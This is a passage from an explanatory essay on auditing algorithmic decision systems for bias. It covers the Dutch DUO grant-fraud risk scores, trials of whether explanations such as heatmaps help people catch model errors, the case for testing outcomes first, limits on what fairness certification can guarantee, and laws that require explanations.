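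The readable rule did help the auditors find the cause of the algorithm's share, once they also had population data. In 2014, 63.3% of grant recipients at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European migration background, compared with 13.2% at university. The proportion with this background was at least 42% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those more than 50 kilometres away. The weights for education and distance therefore raised this group's scores. Age had the opposite effect, because students with this background tended to be older and the rule gave older students fewer points. Nobody could have identified the harmful criteria from the rule alone.

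The outcome figures could also mislead an auditor, who might have cleared the algorithm after checking one ratio for one year. In 2019, students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating. But DUO put students in a separate "unknown" category if it had no address for either parent, which was common among students who had themselves migrated. The children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories.

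Algorithm Audit also couldn't establish whether misuse of the grant was more common in one group, because DUO had checked one group far more than the other and its random sample was too small. The lender has the same problem with applicants it never lends to.

Privacy-Web's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak* (2024) reports that the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for DUO's selection criteria. The government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. In 2026, a state commission recommended that public bodies check people at random or check everyone, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. DUO is building a new detection system, and the education minister has said it will have an independent review before use.

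Many auditors have no data on ethnicity, partly because privacy law restricts its collection. Holstege and colleagues tried to work without it by using software that splits people into clusters that an algorithm treats differently. On the 2014 data, the software found three clusters, in which the algorithm had rated 50%, 19% and 3% of students high risk. They then estimated from official statistics that 41%, 17% and 10% of the students in these clusters had a non-European migration background. The estimated share was therefore higher in clusters where the algorithm had rated more students high risk. But the software could not have shown that the difference involved ethnicity, and Holstege and colleagues say that human experts must judge whether a disparity amounts to discrimination.

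### Whether explanations help people notice errors

Explanations might still improve outcomes indirectly, by helping the people who use or check a model to notice its mistakes. Experiments on people can measure whether anyone benefits, whereas tests with planted faults measure only what an explanation method can reveal.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP, to look for common problems with data and models. They also surveyed 197 data scientists. Participants tended to trust the tools too much and to misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

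People can also miss the errors of a readable model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some participants saw its formula, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This casts some doubt on Rudin's argument that people who understand a model can notice problems, although the participants were members of the public, not experts on the data.

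The most relevant clinical trial deliberately included biased models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model and others with predictions from a systematically biased one, such as a model that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

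| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
| --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The biased model's heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have caught the fault. But the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant.

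Later evidence from medicine is also discouraging. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps, but the further gain was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people each used one of three explanation methods. Those who saw counterfactuals reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than those who saw LIME or LRP, but none of the participants were experts.

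More trust is not necessarily an improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the model's advice was correct. Such a test can't distinguish an explanation that helps people judge the advice from one that makes them agree with anything, so cases with wrong advice matter more to an auditor.

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) reviews several studies in which feature attributions or counterfactuals made little or no difference to how well people performed. But in a few others, one from 2025, researchers designed the explanation to make the answer easier to check, and people relied less on wrong answers and did better overall. In another study, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got answers alone relied on the chatbot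 more, even after it became less accurate.

None of these experiments had auditors or regulators as subjects. The participants mostly made quick decisions about single cases, whereas an auditor has weeks, expects to find faults and can run further tests. The teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game were closer to real auditors, but there were only four teams. Until somebody runs a trial in which auditors look for known faults with and without explanations, a developer can't claim that providing explanations makes an audit more likely to succeed.

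### London's case for accuracy

If explanations do so little for decisions, perhaps auditors should just ask for proof that the model works. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in medicine in 2019. Doctors often rely on evidence that a treatment works without knowing why it does. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. London holds that where people understand the underlying causes poorly, a hospital shouldn't accept a less accurate model because it is easier to explain. The less accurate model would lead to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

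According to Buijsman, the philosopher Maya Krishnan extends this reasoning to discrimination. She argues that auditors can find bias by looking at how outcomes are distributed, and that developers can correct it without an explainable model. The DUO case supports her claim about finding bias. Leaving ethnicity out of the rule did not prevent the disparity, and group statistics revealed it.

Buijsman argues that even if outcomes are what matter, a model's accuracy is a poor guide to them when people make the final decision. In a 2023 experiment that Buijsman describes, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without help, because they usually kept their own answer when the model disagreed. In another study, 181 professional recruiters did worse with a model that was 85%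 accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

This is a good reason to measure the decisions people make with a model, not only the model's predictions. An audit of DUO's algorithm alone would have found a ratio of 2.0 and missed the 6.2. It is a weaker reason to demand explanations, given how little they helped in most of the trials. Buijsman answers that the methods in those trials didn't really explain the models, since people who saw the explanations were no better at predicting what the models would do. That may be right, but these are the methods developers currently offer auditors. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque model leads to better results despite these problems, there is no objection to it on grounds of outcomes.

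A stronger reply to London is that outcome tests cover only the conditions they were run in. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light. People tend to discover mistakes like this only through extensive testing, and even a test at another hospital can miss some shortcuts, as in the COVID-19 X-ray case. The lender may have validated its model in years when few people in any area lost their jobs, without learning how the postcode rating would perform after a large local employer closed. An auditor who saw an explanation showing heavy reliance on the rating would at least know which change in conditions to worry about.

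Outcome tests also don't identify causes. The lender can't fix an impact ratio of 0.60 without knowing whether the gap comes from the postcode rating, from incomes or from staff who override the model. Buijsman points out that a refused applicant who accepts the facts but disputes the reasoning needs to know what the reasoning was.

London is still right that outcome tests should come first. An auditor who has to choose between an explanation and a well-designed outcome test in realistic conditions should choose the test, because it measures the outcomes themselves. The explanation is more useful afterwards, for finding the cause of a bad result or choosing further conditions to test.

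### How much a limited outcome audit can guarantee

Even a good outcome test covers a limited number of decisions, and the company may change its model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage such a change could do. In their set-up, the auditor checks up to B decisions and certifies the model. The company then switches to another model that gives the same answers on the checked decisions but can differ on any others.

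Suppose the lender has dropped the postcode rating and now approves 700 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 660 of 1,000 in group B, a gap of 4 percentage points. To widen the gap as far as possible, it would approve the 300 people it refuses in group A and refuse the 660 it approves in group B. That makes N = 960 decisions it would want to change. The best an auditor can do is spend every check on one of those 960. Whatever the auditor checks, the lender can then increase the gap by at least

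(N − B) / s

where s is the size of the larger group. With 200 checks, this is (960 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.76, so the gap could grow from 4 points to 80.

The guarantee is weaker if the sample must also represent the model realistically. Suppose the auditor checks 100 people from each group, and the gap in the sample must be within 1 point of the true gap. A sample of only refusals in group A and only approvals in group B would fail this condition badly. Under the condition, at most 105 of the 200 checks can fall on decisions that the lender would want to change, and the gap could reach almost 90 points.

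These worst cases assume a company that wants the largest possible gap and a model flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. When Verma and colleagues tried the same manipulation with ordinary classifiers on three public datasets, the gaps grew by less than the formulas allow. More checks reduced the manipulation but didn't eliminate it. Auditors also did better when they chose cases near the model's cut-off, where decisions are easiest to change, than when they chose at random.

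Explaining the certified model would not help, because the lender could still replace it. The auditor has to tie the certificate to the model in use, for example with a cryptographic commitment like ExpProof's, or keep checking the decisions applicants receive.

### What policymakers have used explanations for

Lawmakers have called for explanations for several purposes, but rarely to prove good outcomes. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) examines five cases. The oldest is the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The detailed rules state that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

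One method the official notes suggest is to name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average score. This is close to a SHAP attribution with the average applicant as the baseline. The refusal letter for the lender's rejected applicant would therefore list income and postcode. The letter would be accurate, but it would not show that the impact ratio was 0.60.

Congress wanted to help people improve their credit and to discourage discrimination. The rule can discourage discrimination even if the applicant detects nothing. An officer at one lender said it makes developers ask whether they are "comfortable telling the world" what they rely on. A lender embarrassed to write "your postcode" in a letter might never buy the rating. Other analysts think the letters are too unclear to help consumers much. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that a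 model's complexity did not excuse them from giving reasons, and that reasons taken from an approximation of the model might not be accurate enough.

Colorado gave explanations a smaller role. A 2021 law required the state's insurance regulator to write rules against unfair discrimination by insurers' models. The regulator oversees hundreds of insurers with limited staff, so it was unlikely to be able to evaluate technical explanations. Early discussions concentrated on testing outcomes by race, which would be inferred from names and addresses because insurers often don't record it. Insurers could use explanations internally to find out why a model had failed. The 2011 guidance for US banks, since replaced, also suited this use because it encouraged staff to challenge models with several tests, none of them conclusive.

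The European Commission proposed, then withdrew, an EU directive on AI liability that would have let courts order companies to disclose documentation and logs. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* predicted that explanations would carry more weight under such a presumption, since they rarely prove by themselves that an algorithm caused a particular injury.

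Idaho legislators turned to transparency because they couldn't agree about outcomes. The first version of a 2019 bill on tools that help judges decide whom to jail before trial would have banned any tool that was not "free from bias". Witnesses pointed out that definitions of fairness conflict and asked who would do the testing and pay for it. The sponsors removed the ban but kept a requirement to open the tools' data and records to public inspection, and the bill passed almost unanimously. Three and a half years later, it was hard to identify any effect. The state's largest county was still using a revised version of its simple questionnaire, and the local civil society groups consulted for the study had no sustained programme for examining such tools.
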